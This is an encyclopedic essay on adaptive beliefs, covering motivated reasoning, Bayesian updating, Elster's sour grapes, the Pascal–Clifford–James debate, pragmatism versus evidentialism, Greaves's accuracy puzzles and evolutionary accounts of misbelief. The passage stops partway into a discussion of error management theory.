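# Adaptive beliefs: how belief formation can be shaped to serve an agent's interests

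## What it means for a belief to serve its holder

An adaptive belief is one that someone forms or keeps partly because holding it benefits them, not only because the evidence supports it. A patient may expect to recover because the scans look good, because the alternative is hard to live with, or for both reasons. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and evolutionary biologists have studied how such benefits help explain what people believe, and computer scientists now study something similar in artificial agents that learn from reward.

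A belief can benefit its holder in more than one way. Mainstream economics treats beliefs only as inputs to decisions, so a belief is worth whatever the resulting choices are worth. In *Thoughts and Players*, Molnar and Loewenstein contrast this with an older view, which some economists have revived, that beliefs about one's own worth or prospects are themselves sources of pleasure and pain. An overconfident boxer may train harder, and he may also enjoy thinking he is good. Other people's reactions also matter. Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer point out in *Toward A Cognitive Science Of Beliefs* that when a whole community shares a mistake, conforming may serve a person better than dissenting.

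### Credence and Bayesian updating

Philosophers have no agreed definition of belief. Many treat it as the attitude of taking a proposition to be true. Others identify it with a disposition to act as if the proposition were true, as when people reach for an umbrella when they believe it is raining. On either view, people can be more or less confident in what they believe. Philosophers call this degree of belief a credence and express it as a probability between 0 and 1.

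The standard rule for changing a credence when evidence comes in is Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is the hypothesis and E the new evidence. P(H) is the prior, the credence before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the posterior, the credence after it. Sommer and colleagues explain the rule with someone who finds the ground wet and wonders whether it rained in the night. Suppose this person is a farmer in a dry region, with a prior of 0.2 for rain. Rain would leave the ground wet with probability 0.9. Without rain the probability is still 0.3, since a neighbour sometimes runs a sprinkler. The overall probability of wet ground is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the posterior for rain is 0.18 / 0.42, or about 0.43. Dry ground would have lowered the credence to about 0.03.

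The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. The prior odds of rain are 1 to 4. Wet ground is three times as probable with rain as without it, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of 0.43, as before. Bayesian updating means revising credences in this way. The result depends only on the prior and the evidence, so the farmer's need for rain does not affect it.

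### Where an interest can get in

Now suppose that the farmer badly needs rain. First, the wish could raise the prior. *Priors and desires* (Mayraz, 2011) models wishful thinking as if an event's payoff were part of the evidence for how likely it is. A single parameter sets the direction and strength of the effect, and it is positive for optimists and negative for pessimists. If the farmer's wish counted like evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the prior odds would rise from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2, and after the farmer saw wet ground, the credence in rain would be 0.6 when it should be 0.43. Someone who checked only how the farmer responded to the wet ground would find no error, because Bayes' rule governs changes in credence and does not determine the prior.

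A wish can also change the weight of the evidence. If the farmer half forgets the sprinkler and assigns a probability of 0.1 to wet ground without rain, the likelihood ratio becomes 9 and the credence rises to 0.69. People make this mistake even without a wish. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the experimental literature, reports that people often ask how well an observation fits the hypothesis they have in mind and neglect how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false. A wish can make this neglect selective, so that the farmer accepts wet ground at face value but wonders whether a dry rain gauge has a leak.

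An agent can also shape its beliefs more subtly, by choosing what to look at, but a careful updater cannot plan to become more hopeful this way. Before going outside, the farmer should expect to find wet ground with probability 0.42, which would lead to a credence of 0.43, and dry ground with probability 0.58, which would lead to a credence of 0.03. Weighted by their probabilities, these credences average out at the original 0.2. Choosing a biased place to look raises the average only if the farmer fails to allow for the bias, for example by inspecting the strip beside a sprinkler that was running all night and treating it like any other ground. Not looking at all cannot raise a credence, but it can keep evidence from changing a comfortable one.

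Much the same holds for when someone stops looking. Suppose the farmer's prior is accurate, so it rains on one night in five, and enough checking would always settle the matter. A farmer who always checks to the end finishes sure of rain on one morning in five. A farmer who stops early only if the credence reaches one half can finish at one half on as many as two mornings in five. It did rain on half of those mornings, so the wish has changed how often the farmer ends up hopeful without making any credence inaccurate. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues explained the effect of goals on reasoning in roughly this way. According to *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda 1990), they held that people with different goals follow essentially the same sequence of thought but "freeze" it at different points.

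Finally, motivation can bias memory. In Kunda's example, someone who wants to believe in their academic future may recall more of their past successes than their failures. A student with ten good results and ten bad ones who remembers eight of the good and four of the bad can reason soundly but from a record that is two-thirds good. People can also misremember what they used to think. In experiments by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn that Nickerson describes, participants remembered evidence as fitting their theories better than it had, sometimes because they misremembered the evidence and sometimes the theory.

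### Motivated reasoning and confirmation bias

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered towards a conclusion the reasoner wants to reach. Most later work starts from Kunda's account, which distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Kunda counted reasoning under either goal as motivated, but later writers mostly reserve the term for the directional kind.

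On her account, people with a directional goal try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. The goal affects this search by changing which memories come to mind, which rules of inference people apply and which new theories they put together. Because they do not notice that a different goal would have turned up different material, they keep what she called, borrowing from Pyszczynski and Greenberg, an "illusion of objectivity". If this is right, wishes should influence beliefs most where the evidence is mixed or vague, and strong evidence should often stop people from believing what they want.

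Research on accuracy provides some of the best support for the idea that goals affect how people search for information. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, people who expected to have to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions, but only if they learned of this before they saw the evidence. Telling them afterwards made no difference. The goal therefore seems to have changed how people took in the information, not just how cautiously they reported a view. But wanting to be accurate doesn't always improve judgment. Tetlock and Boettger found that irrelevant details had more influence on people who expected to justify their predictions, apparently because they thought harder about all the material, including the useless parts.

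Beliefs that look self-serving may come from ordinary inference rather than motivation, and this explanation dominated the field in the 1970s. For example, a student with a long record of good marks who fails an exam may blame bad luck because that record makes it the more plausible explanation. The student would then reach the same conclusion without wanting it to be true. Critics such as Dale Miller and Michael Ross argued that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could be explained this way, and some theorists concluded that no experiment could settle the question. Kunda responded by studying the mechanism. Experiments help most when they vary what people want while keeping what they know the same, because a self-serving conclusion alone is weak evidence that motivation caused it.

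Confirmation bias needs similar care. It means giving more weight to evidence that favours what one already believes or has chosen. Nickerson uses the term broadly, for partial seeking as well as partial interpreting, and stresses that it is mostly unwitting, unlike the deliberate one-sidedness of a lawyer. He also separates a motivated form, in defence of a belief the person values, from an unmotivated one. The unmotivated form shows up in a task that Peter Wason devised in 1960. An experimenter presents the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asks for the rule behind them. Participants typically guess "successive even numbers" and then test the guess with more successive even numbers. If the true rule is "any increasing numbers", every test gets a yes and the wrong guess survives. Nobody in the experiment has anything riding on even numbers. (Even here the reading is open to dispute: a participant who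 tries 3, 5, 7 may be trying to rule out even numbers, and the choice alone does not reveal the intention.)

Confirmation bias can therefore keep an adaptive belief in place, but finding it does not establish that the belief is adaptive.

### Elster on situation, interest and the benefits of bias

In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and walks away disparaging them. Bovens (2021) observes in *Self-Management* that what the fox says depends on the version. In some, he says he has no taste for grapes, and so changes a desire. In the versions by Phaedrus and Samuel Croxall, he decides that the grapes are unripe, and so changes a belief. If the grapes are in fact ripe, only the fox who changed his belief is mistaken. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, gave the altered desire its standard name, an "adaptive preference". An adaptive belief is a belief altered in the same way.

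The book's fourth chapter, available online as *Belief, bias and ideology* (2016), is mainly about ideology, which Elster explained through either the position or the interest of a social group. He connected this to a general division of biased beliefs into illusions, which come from a person's situation, and distortions, which come from a person's interests. Illusions have what psychologists call "cold" causes, while distortions, such as wishful thinking, have "hot" ones.

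A hospital doctor who sees only the worst cases of a disease, and so overrates how dangerous it is, has a situation-induced belief. The doctor gains nothing by it and would make the same mistake even while hoping the disease was less dangerous. The mother in Arthur Miller's play *All My Sons*, an example Bovens uses, has an interest-induced belief. Her son, a pilot, is missing in action and everything points to his death, but she goes on polishing his shoes for his return. A neighbour with the same information and no such attachment would have given up hope. Many real cases are harder to sort, because a person's position and interests tend to go together. A landlord who believes that rent control always fails has probably heard mostly from other landlords, and also stands to lose money from rent control.

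Elster accepted that wishful thinking sometimes has useful consequences, but he thought that in general it gives only temporary relief, because the frustration returns when the person has to face the facts. He also argued that useful mistakes are essentially by-products, so nobody can coherently make a policy of them. Someone who set out to hold a false belief for its effects would need to know it was false in order to choose it. This is a strong objection to planning one's own errors, but a much weaker one to the idea that useful errors could come from natural selection, which involves no planning, or from another person who plans them and conceals the truth.

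Three claims about a belief need different kinds of evidence: that it is biased, that the believer's interests caused the bias, and that the bias benefits the believer. The doctor's belief is biased, but no interest caused the bias. An interest did shape the mother's hope, but it is unclear whether the hope leaves her better off. Arguments about adaptive belief very often make the mistake of establishing one of these claims and assuming the others.

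### Lookalikes

Cautious action on an accurate belief is easy to mistake for a biased belief. A driver who puts an umbrella in the car when the chance of rain is 20% need not think rain is likely. Bringing the umbrella takes little effort and getting soaked is unpleasant, so the driver has reason to bring it even with a credence of 0.2. Evolutionary arguments for useful false beliefs depend largely on when this kind of caution is not enough.

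A belief that benefits its holder only by luck is not adaptive either. An adaptive belief is one whose benefits help explain why the person has it. If a traveller misremembers a departure time, misses the flight and so escapes a crash, the false belief has saved the traveller's life, but that benefit played no part in producing or sustaining the belief.

Other errors come only from limited computation. Sommer and colleagues argue that psychologists are often too quick to explain seemingly irrational beliefs by hidden functions, given how hard it is to form beliefs rationally. They cite the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's calculation that checking just 138 logically independent propositions for consistency would take twenty billion years, even at one line of the truth table per "time a light ray takes to traverse the diameter of a proton". Any real mind has to use shortcuts, and some of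 its conclusions will be false. Even flawless reasoning goes wrong when it starts from false premises. A shortcut does serve the person by saving time and effort, but that benefit comes from the procedure, not from the resulting belief. If a shortcut misleads people who hope for rain as much as people who dread it, the error is not evidence of adaptive belief.

Finally, some beliefs help make themselves true. For example, a climber's confidence that she will make a jump can steady her as she jumps. If it raises her chance of success far enough, her confidence is accurate once she has it, and there is no need to posit a bias.

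### What does the shaping

Interests can shape beliefs over very different timescales. In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues order the processes that fit behaviour to circumstances by how long they take, from thinking, which can take seconds, to learning and development over a lifetime, to slower changes in markets, cultures and genes. For beliefs, we can add that people sometimes manage their own on purpose, and that they train one another's.

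Selection over generations works only on what organisms do. It can favour unwarranted self-confidence if confident individuals leave more descendants, whether or not the confidence makes them happy. Learning within a life works through feedback, which can be one-sided. A person who falls ill after a first oyster and never eats another misses the evidence that oysters are usually safe. Bhui and colleagues discuss this pattern as the "hot stove effect". Kunda's theory concerns processing in the moment, when a present goal directs attention and memory over a few seconds or minutes.

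Deliberate self-management is the odd case, because Elster held that believing at will is conceptually impossible. People who try it tend to do so indirectly. Blaise Pascal advised those who wanted religious faith but could not make themselves believe to attend Mass and use holy water, and let belief follow. Bovens connects this advice with an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Merrill Carlsmith in the 1950s, in which the experimenters had people do a dull task and then asked them to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those who were paid little to say so were more likely to report afterwards that they had enjoyed it, apparently because they had no better explanation of their own behaviour. The deliberate version is peculiar, as Bovens says, because someone who goes to Mass in order to become convinced should not treat their attendance as a sign that God exists.

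Training by someone else avoids that problem because the trainer can know what is going on while the learner does not. A sales manager may praise and promote staff who sincerely believe in the product, and the developers of an AI system may reward some of its conclusions more than others. But a trainer has interests too. If the staff come to believe in a bad product and the company profits, the belief serves the company. It is adaptive for the staff only so far as they gain from holding it, through praise and promotions, which also help to sustain the belief.

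## Philosophical arguments over whether benefits can justify a belief

Showing that a person's interests shaped a belief does not settle whether the person was entitled to hold it. Philosophers have argued about this for centuries, and the modern debate starts from Blaise Pascal's wager, William Clifford's attack on comfortable beliefs, and William James's reply to Clifford.

### Pascal, Clifford and James

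In the seventeenth century, Pascal thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, so he treated the matter as a bet. Believers win an infinite reward if God exists and lose at most something finite if God does not. If someone's credence that God exists is p, the expected value of believing is p times infinity minus a finite loss. This is infinite for any p above zero, so the evidence makes no difference unless it rules God out completely.

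In *The Will to Believe*, James doubts that Pascal's wager could move anyone who was not already inclined to believe. Anyone can promise an infinite reward. James imagines the Mahdi, the redeemer whom many Muslims expect, writing to offer eternal happiness to all who acknowledge him. A Protestant audience would ignore the letter, although Pascal's calculation applies equally to its offer.

Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) describes a shipowner who is about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. He doubts that it is seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages, puts his trust in Providence, and talks himself into a sincere belief that it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. His interests biased his belief, and he profited from it. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths, and thought he would have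 been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because the wrong lay in how he formed the belief. Clifford's general rule was that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence.

One could object that the shipowner's fault was sending the ship, and that he could have had it inspected whatever he believed. Clifford replied that people who already hold a belief, or even wish to hold it, cannot investigate it as fairly as people in real doubt. He added that every belief affects later conduct and other people, and that each lapse makes a person more credulous. These are claims about consequences, so they would not count against a comforting belief that harmed nobody and left the believer's habits of mind intact. Clifford thought no such beliefs existed, which is a very strong factual claim.

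James defended a right to believe beyond the evidence, but only under conditions that many summaries leave out. The choice between two hypotheses must be:

- live, so that both have some appeal to the person choosing;
- forced, so that there is no way to avoid choosing;
- momentous, so that the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and the decision is hard to reverse.

For James, the choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one is not forced, because one can stay at home. A chemist who spends a year on a hypothesis faces no momentous choice, because only the year is lost if it fails. James also required that the intellect be unable to settle the question. He thought that most scientific questions fall outside his conditions and that scientists should wait for the evidence. The shipowner's belief falls outside them too, since an inspection could have told him whether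 his ship was seaworthy.

James argued that where the conditions hold, suspending judgment is also a decision that the evidence does not dictate. Believing truths and avoiding errors are different aims, since someone who believes nothing makes no mistakes but misses every truth. How much error to risk for the chance of a truth depends on what a person cares about, and James thought Clifford's rule simply expressed a strong fear of being fooled.

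This argument is more persuasive about the general trade-off than about religion, where James wanted to apply it. He said the religious choice is forced because agnostics miss the benefits of faith as surely as atheists do. But that is true only if the benefits require belief, and someone who lives religiously while remaining unsure might get many of them.

### Judging beliefs as we judge actions

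Evidentialism, usually traced to Clifford, is the view that only evidence of a proposition's truth can be a reason to believe it. Pragmatism about belief is the view that the benefits of holding a belief can also be reasons to hold it. Many pragmatists think there are reasons of both kinds. Susanna Rinard goes further in *No Exception for Belief* (2017), defending a principle she calls Equal Treatment, which says that whatever settles whether it is rational to wear a raincoat or mow the lawn also settles whether it is rational to believe something. If wearing the raincoat is rational because no alternative has a higher expected value, then a belief is rational when no alternative to it has a higher expected value. On this view, evidence matters only because, and only when, following it is useful. In *Equal Treatment for Belief*, Rinard makes the same claim about what people should believe,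 in the sense of "should" that settles what to do.

She has two main arguments. One is that a single standard for everything is simpler than a separate standard for belief. The other is that Equal Treatment gives better answers in particular cases. Rinard (2015), in *Against the New Evidentialists*, describes a patient whose chance of surviving an illness is about 20% if she believes she will survive and about 5% if she does not. Evidentialists have to say that she should not believe it, even though the belief would quadruple her chances. (Psychologists' work on positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself or one's future, raises the question of how common such cases are.)

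Equal Treatment can also explain why evidence usually seems to be all that matters. People who want to catch a train, buy a sound house or prove a theorem generally do better with true beliefs. Rinard compares someone who always follows the evidence to a singer who always sings in key. Singing in key is nearly always sensible, but not when a tyrant threatens to torture any singer who does it.

Two common objections do not apply to Rinard's view. The view does not license wishful thinking, because what someone wishes were true often differs from what it would be good for them to believe. Rinard wishes she would sprout wings if she jumped off her roof, but believing it would be a disaster. The view also does not require people to be able to believe things at will. Nobody can join a professional association just by willing it, but joining one can still be rational, because people can do it by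 filling in forms. Rinard accepts a counterintuitive consequence of the view. If a reliable and powerful being offered everyone a life of bliss in return for her believing a contradiction, it would be rational for her to believe it.

In *Evidentialism Doesn't Make an Exception for Belief*, Singh attacks the argument from simplicity. Rinard's examples of ordinary states include wearing a raincoat, listening to a CD and playing with a dog. These are either actions or the results of actions, and almost everyone agrees that benefits can justify actions. If someone put a raincoat on you while you slept, it would be odd to call you rational or irrational for wearing it. Singh thinks belief belongs with attitudes such as fear, hope and regret, which people can have directly in response to reasons.

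For these attitudes, philosophers distinguish the right kind of reason from the wrong kind. A snake's venom is the right kind of reason to fear it, because it bears on whether the snake is dangerous. A cash prize for fearing a kitten is the wrong kind, because it makes the fear profitable without making the kitten dangerous. On Singh's account, each attitude has a condition under which it is correct, and only considerations that bear on this condition affect whether the attitude is rational. Fear is correct if its object is dangerous, and belief is correct if the proposition is true. Evidence is whatever bears on truth, so only evidence can make a belief rational. Evidentialism then follows from a general rule about attitudes.

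Singh does not expect this to persuade pragmatists, who can reject the general rule. Rinard herself suggests that harmful anger or guilt should sometimes be avoided even when the injustice or wrongdoing was real. But Singh shows that simplicity favours neither side, because each has a uniform theory. The two sides disagree about whether belief is more like wearing a raincoat or more like fear. The patient's case is still a problem for evidentialists, many of whom respond that her optimism is worth acquiring but not rational to hold.

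### Believing and getting oneself to believe

This response depends on separating whether it is rational to believe something, which depends on the evidence, from whether it is rational to get oneself to believe it. Getting oneself to believe something is an action, so its benefits can count. On this view, if a pill would make the patient optimistic, she should take it, even though she should not have the belief it would give her. The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Nishi Shah both defend versions of this view.

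Rinard objects that nobody can follow both pieces of advice, since anyone who takes the pill will end up with the belief. Evidentialists can avoid the conflict by saying only that the patient should try to believe, because one can try and fail. Rinard responds with a case of two mines, each with hundreds of trapped miners. An eccentric billionaire will rescue the miners in a mine only if their captain believes that the number of stars is even, and neither captain has evidence either way. Both try to believe it. Captain Merriweather succeeds and his miners live, while Captain Bellwether fails and his miners die. On the evidentialist's view, Bellwether did everything he should have done, while Merriweather should not have believed. Rinard thinks instead that Merriweather did everything he should have done and Bellwether did not.

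In *Problems with purely pragmatic belief*, Avni (2021) argues that the captains deserve equal praise. Avni first imagines that the billionaire had instead offered to save the miners if a captain asked for a coin toss and the coin landed heads. Both captains ask but only one wins, and nobody would call the winner a hero. Avni then replaces the coin with a pill that has a 50% chance of producing the belief, and the pill with any other method that is equally likely to work. Neither change seems to make one captain more admirable than the other, and the final version is Rinard's case, provided that both men tried equally hard.

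Avni is probably right about praise, but this is a weaker objection to Equal Treatment than it seems. Rinard can say that Bellwether failed to do what he should have done but was not to blame. Avni needs a similar distinction to explain why Merriweather is blameless for believing something he should not have believed.

A harder case for the evidentialist involves no action. In *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief*, Reisner (2016) supposes that something terrible will happen unless you believe a certain falsehood, and that doing anything to cause the belief would cancel the benefit. You already believe it, but you did nothing to cause the belief and have no desire to hold it, so the evidentialist has no sensible action or desire to approve of. Reisner finds it hard to accept that nothing about you is as it should be. An evidentialist can reply that it is very good that you have the belief but that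 you have no reason to have it, just as it can be good that someone is tall. Whether this reply is enough depends on whether one thinks beliefs are more open to reasons of this sort than height is.

Avni also argues that Equal Treatment gives bad practical advice. Rinard had suggested that if believing that crime rates differ between races would lead to racial profiling and its harms, this is a strong reason not to believe it, even if the evidence supports it. Avni imagines a police officer who reads a perfectly reliable report of such a difference. The officer could believe the report, investigate the cause and still refuse to profile anyone, but an officer who refuses to believe it has no reason to ask what explains the difference, and so may never discover that discrimination causes it. This is a good objection to Rinard's treatment of the example, but not to Equal Treatment itself. If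 believing the report would help to expose an injustice, Equal Treatment would count that as a benefit of believing it, although the officer would have to estimate this benefit before knowing what an investigation would find.

Finally, Avni constructs a dilemma in which the billionaire offers to save the miners if the captain believes that the number of stars is even and believes nothing that he should believe according to Equal Treatment. Since so many lives are at stake, under Equal Treatment he should do both. But then he should believe that the number of stars is even, so he should also not believe it. The offer resembles the liar paradox because it refers to the verdict of the theory used to assess it. The same difficulty arises for the evidentialist's own theory of action if, under that theory, actions are assessed by their consequences. The billionaire could offer to save the miners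 if the captain raises his arm and does nothing that he should do according to that theory.

### Deliberation about what to believe

Another argument for evidentialism starts from how people make up their minds. Someone wondering whether to believe that it will rain looks at the sky or a forecast, and once they decide that it will rain, they usually have nothing left to decide about what to believe. Shah calls this feature transparency, because the question of whether to believe p gives way to the question of whether p is true. Decisions about how to act are different, since someone can settle every fact about a concert and still wonder whether to go.

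Shah gets from transparency to evidentialism by adding the principle that a consideration is a reason to do something only if it can lead a person to do it in the way that a premise in deliberation does. The rewards of believing in God might lead someone to attend church, which might lead to belief, but Shah thinks the rewards cannot produce the belief directly. He concludes that they may be reasons for going to church but are not reasons for believing. Kelly makes a related argument about a convert who was persuaded by Pascal but later decides that believing has no benefit. The convert would not immediately stop believing, and Kelly takes this as a sign that the belief was never based on the reward.

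Rinard answers each step separately. She says that transparency begs the question if "whether to believe p" means "whether I should believe p". A pragmatist with a button that produces belief in an afterlife could be sure that there is no afterlife and still wonder whether to press it. She also says that the principle about reasons rules out too much. The warmth of wool is a reason to wear wool socks when you go snowshoeing, but it fails Shah's and Kelly's tests. It does not directly result in your wearing the socks, but leads you to open a drawer and put them on. If your feet later get too hot, you go on wearing the socks until you stop to change them.

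An evidentialist might say that warmth is really a reason for intending to wear the socks, and that it produces this intention directly. Rinard replies with a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. Someone will receive a large sum if they intend today to drink a toxin tomorrow, whether or not they then drink it. The toxin would make them ill for a couple of hours. The money makes the intention valuable but cannot easily produce it, because they know that by tomorrow there will be no point in drinking. Rinard concludes that the benefits of an intention also fail the evidentialists' test. Singh draws the opposite lesson from the puzzle, that rewards for having an attitude are the wrong kind of reason even when the attitude is an intention.

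Reisner replies that asking whether p is true does not guarantee that people will answer with evidence. Someone on their deathbed may reason that annihilation is too terrible to contemplate, so they will be reincarnated. They have asked whether p is true and answered from a premise about what they can bear. Evidentialists will call this bad reasoning, but that assumes only evidence is relevant, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

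Both replies are compatible with the psychological observation that most people cannot come to believe something just by noticing that it would benefit them. The observation fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, in which people need a justification that looks respectable before they can reach the conclusion they want. Rinard thinks a benefit can still be the reason for a belief formed this way, with evidence serving only as the means. Similarly, a driver's reason for slowing down can be to avoid a speeding ticket, and pressing the brake is only the means. Rinard concedes that neither side has an argument that should persuade the other.

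### Beliefs that help make themselves true

An evidentialist can dismiss benefits like money, survival and peace of mind as irrelevant to rational belief. The case is less simple when a belief changes the facts it is about, as in James's best examples. A person who assumes that a new acquaintance will like them acts warmly, and this often makes the acquaintance like them. A few robbers can loot a train because each passenger expects that no one else would join them in resisting. If all the passengers believed that the others would join in, they would resist, and the belief would be true. James thought it absurd to forbid a belief that helps create the fact it is about.

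When a belief affects the facts it is about, its accuracy depends on how those facts respond. Hilary Greaves introduced several cases in 2013 that make this precise. In one, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Any credence therefore matches the chance it produces, and if he is certain that he will succeed, he will. In another case, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers to promote people who lack confidence. If her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance is 1 − x, so only a credence of 0.5 matches the resulting chance. Being certain that she won't be promoted would be best for her career, but she would be wrong because she would then get the promotion.

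Rinard's patient is more like Alice than like Bob. If believing that she will survive means having a high credence, say 0.9, then the belief raises her chance of survival only to 0.2, and she is badly overconfident. If she lowers her credence to 0.2, she no longer believes that she will survive, and her chance falls to 0.05.

Matching credence to chance does not settle what Bob should believe, which makes his the easiest kind of case for pragmatism. Reisner gives a version in which you know all the rules. A computer reads your mind and asks what number will appear on its screen. If you believe it will be some positive number n, the screen will show n/2 + 1. If you believe it will be zero or a negative number n, the screen will show n/2 − 1. If you have no such belief, it will show 16. If you believe the number will be 28, the screen will show 15, so your belief will be false. Suspending judgment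 also fails, because you know it will produce 16, and if you then expect 16, the screen will show 9. But if you believe the number will be 2 or −2, the screen will show the number you believe.

Reisner argues that you should hold one of these two beliefs, although before you form either you have no evidence for it over the other. If so, evidence for a proposition cannot be the only kind of reason to believe it. Now suppose there is a prize for believing −2. Either belief would be true if you held it, so it is hard to see what would be wrong with choosing the one that wins the prize. This is a much weaker claim than Equal Treatment, because it lets you use the prize only to choose between beliefs that would be true once held. An evidentialist could accept it by allowing that knowing a belief would make itself true is a legitimate reason to hold it, and still reject believing falsehoods for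 profit.

### Greaves's imps and the price of accuracy

Many philosophers appeal to accuracy to explain why people should follow the evidence. On this view, a rational person has the credences they expect to be most accurate. Under squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy, a credence of q in a proposition has an error of (1 − q)² if the proposition is true and q² if it is false. When the chance of the proposition is p, the expected error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is lowest when q = p, where it equals p(1 − p). People therefore minimize their expected error by matching their credences to the chances, at least when their credences do not affect the chances.

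In Greaves's best-known case, Emily is walking through a garden and can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten other children, imps who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse, and each may come out to play in a minute. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 − x/2 chance of coming out. Emily knows all this and wants only to be accurate about the eleven children.

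If she believes her eyes, her credence x in the visible child is 1, and each of the other ten has a 0.5 chance of coming out. Her best credence in each of them is then 0.5. She makes no error about the visible child and has an expected error of 0.25 for each of the ten, or 2.5 in total. If she instead has a credence of 0 in the visible child, the other ten are certain to come out, and she can be certain that they will. She then has an error of 1 about the visible child and none about the rest, so her total error falls from 2.5 to 1.

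Credences in between do not help her. With n children in the summerhouse, the lowest expected error she can reach is

1 + (n/4 − 1)(2x − x²).

The term 2x − x² rises from 0 to 1 as x does. With fewer than four children, she does best by believing what she sees. With exactly four, what she believes makes no difference, and with more than four, she does best by denying that the child is there.

Nearly everyone agrees that it would be irrational for Emily to deny what she plainly sees. Yet if rational belief is whatever maximises expected accuracy, she should give up one obvious truth to gain ten others. The evidentialist cannot object that this is the wrong kind of benefit, because the only benefit is accuracy. The accuracy theory was meant to explain why people should follow the evidence, but in this case it implies that she should ignore it. Pascal's wager and economists' models of optimal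 expectations, where people hold the beliefs that make them best off overall, have the same structure but involve benefits other than accuracy.

James Joyce and Brian Weatherson replied that the calculation leaves out most of Emily's errors. If she is certain that the visible child is absent and that the first summerhouse child will come out, she is also certain, wrongly, that both are true. Her one false belief makes her wrong about a great many such combinations. Suppose we average her error over every proposition that can be built from the eleven, counting each equally. If she is certain of one false description of the whole garden, she is completely wrong about half of these propositions, for an average error of 0.5. If she believes her eyes and is unsure about the other ten, her average error is just under 0.25, so taking the bribe no longer makes her more accurate overall.

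This is a good answer to the original bribe, but it depends on counting every proposition equally, including long and pointless combinations, when Emily might care only about the eleven simple ones. Even if every proposition counts equally, a smaller bribe still lowers her expected error slightly. If she has a credence of 0.5 that the visible child is there, each of the others will come out with a chance of 0.75. Provided that she treats the children as independent, her average expected error is then about 0.2489, against 0.2498 if she believes what she sees. A theory that forbids bribes in principle should not allow even this tiny gain.

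Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein change the method of assessment instead of the count. They appeal to direction of fit, the idea that an action succeeds by changing the world to match an aim, while a belief succeeds by matching the world. They conclude that we should assess a credence by how well it fits the world, without giving it credit for making the world easier to be right about. Whatever the ten children do, a lower credence that the visible child is there only adds error, so Emily should be certain that the child is there.

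Their reply gives the right answer about Emily and does not depend on how many children there are or which propositions we count. It also separates having a credence from bringing it about. If Emily could press a button that made her deny what she sees, and she cared only about her total accuracy over the eleven propositions, pressing it could be rational even though the resulting credence would not be. The drawback is that accuracy can no longer be simply a goal that rational beliefs promote, and defenders of the theory have to explain why fitting the world matters in a way that producing more accurate beliefs does not.

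## Evolutionary models of when false beliefs are favoured

Natural selection can spread a way of forming beliefs whether or not the beliefs are rational. The usual presumption is that it favours ways that produce accurate beliefs, because animals use their beliefs to find food, avoid predators and choose mates, and those that make mistakes tend to leave fewer offspring. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, start from this presumption and look for exceptions. They call any false belief a misbelief, and ask whether humans evolved to hold some misbeliefs because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

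### Three tests for an evolved misbelief

Most false beliefs can be explained without assuming that they benefit the believer. People have incomplete evidence, other people lie to them, and sometimes the brain malfunctions. McKay and Dennett mention a patient who became convinced that he was dead after a motorcycle accident injured his brain. Healthy brains also make mistakes in conditions they did not evolve to handle. For example, a straight stick looks bent in water because our visual system does not correct for refraction, and this error has no benefit.

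For McKay and Dennett, a misbelief is an adaptation in its own right only if it meets three conditions:

- Beliefs of its kind benefited the people who held them regularly over evolutionary time, and not just by luck.
- A policy of acting cautiously or boldly, without the belief, cannot account for the benefit.
- The misbelief itself was useful, and was not just a side effect of a useful system.

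A false belief does not count as adaptive if it helps the believer only by luck, as when it makes a traveller miss a flight that crashes, or if the benefit goes to someone else, as when a person falls for a lie and the liar gains.

A false belief can be useful without its falsity being what makes it useful. If parents look after a child better when they think she is exceptionally clever, the belief is just as useful if she is. McKay and Dennett therefore expect evolution to have produced tendencies to believe certain things without good evidence, rather than a mechanism for believing falsehoods. These tendencies produce adaptive misbeliefs whenever the things believed happen to be untrue.

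They also suggest that useful misbeliefs should be rare because people learn to correct for a constant distortion. For example, an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes fast every night helps its owner get up only until the owner notices and starts subtracting ten minutes. Similarly, people who put on distorting lenses are badly disoriented at first, but within days they move around almost normally. A misbelief can keep its effect only if the rest of the mind does not learn to discount it.

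### Error management and the cost of false alarms

The best-known evolutionary argument for biased judgment is error management theory, which Haselton first proposed with David Buss and developed further in *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006). It applies to uncertain judgments where one kind of mistake was regularly more harmful than the other over evolutionary history. Selection should then favour a bias towards the less harmful mistake, even if the total number of mistakes goes up.

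Supporters have used the theory to explain why people overestimate the chance that food is contaminated and why they expect an approaching sound to arrive sooner than it does. Its most debated application is to courtship. Haselton and Buss argued that a man lost more by missing a woman's real interest, and with it a chance to have children, than by wasting some time on a woman who wasn't interested. They therefore predicted that men would overestimate women's sexual interest. They also predicted that women would underestimate men's commitment, because trusting a man who then left did a woman more harm than doubting one who would have stayed.

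In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) state the general idea that biases "in behavior or cognition" can improve decisions. Biases in behavior are very different from biases in cognition, and a simple calculation shows why.

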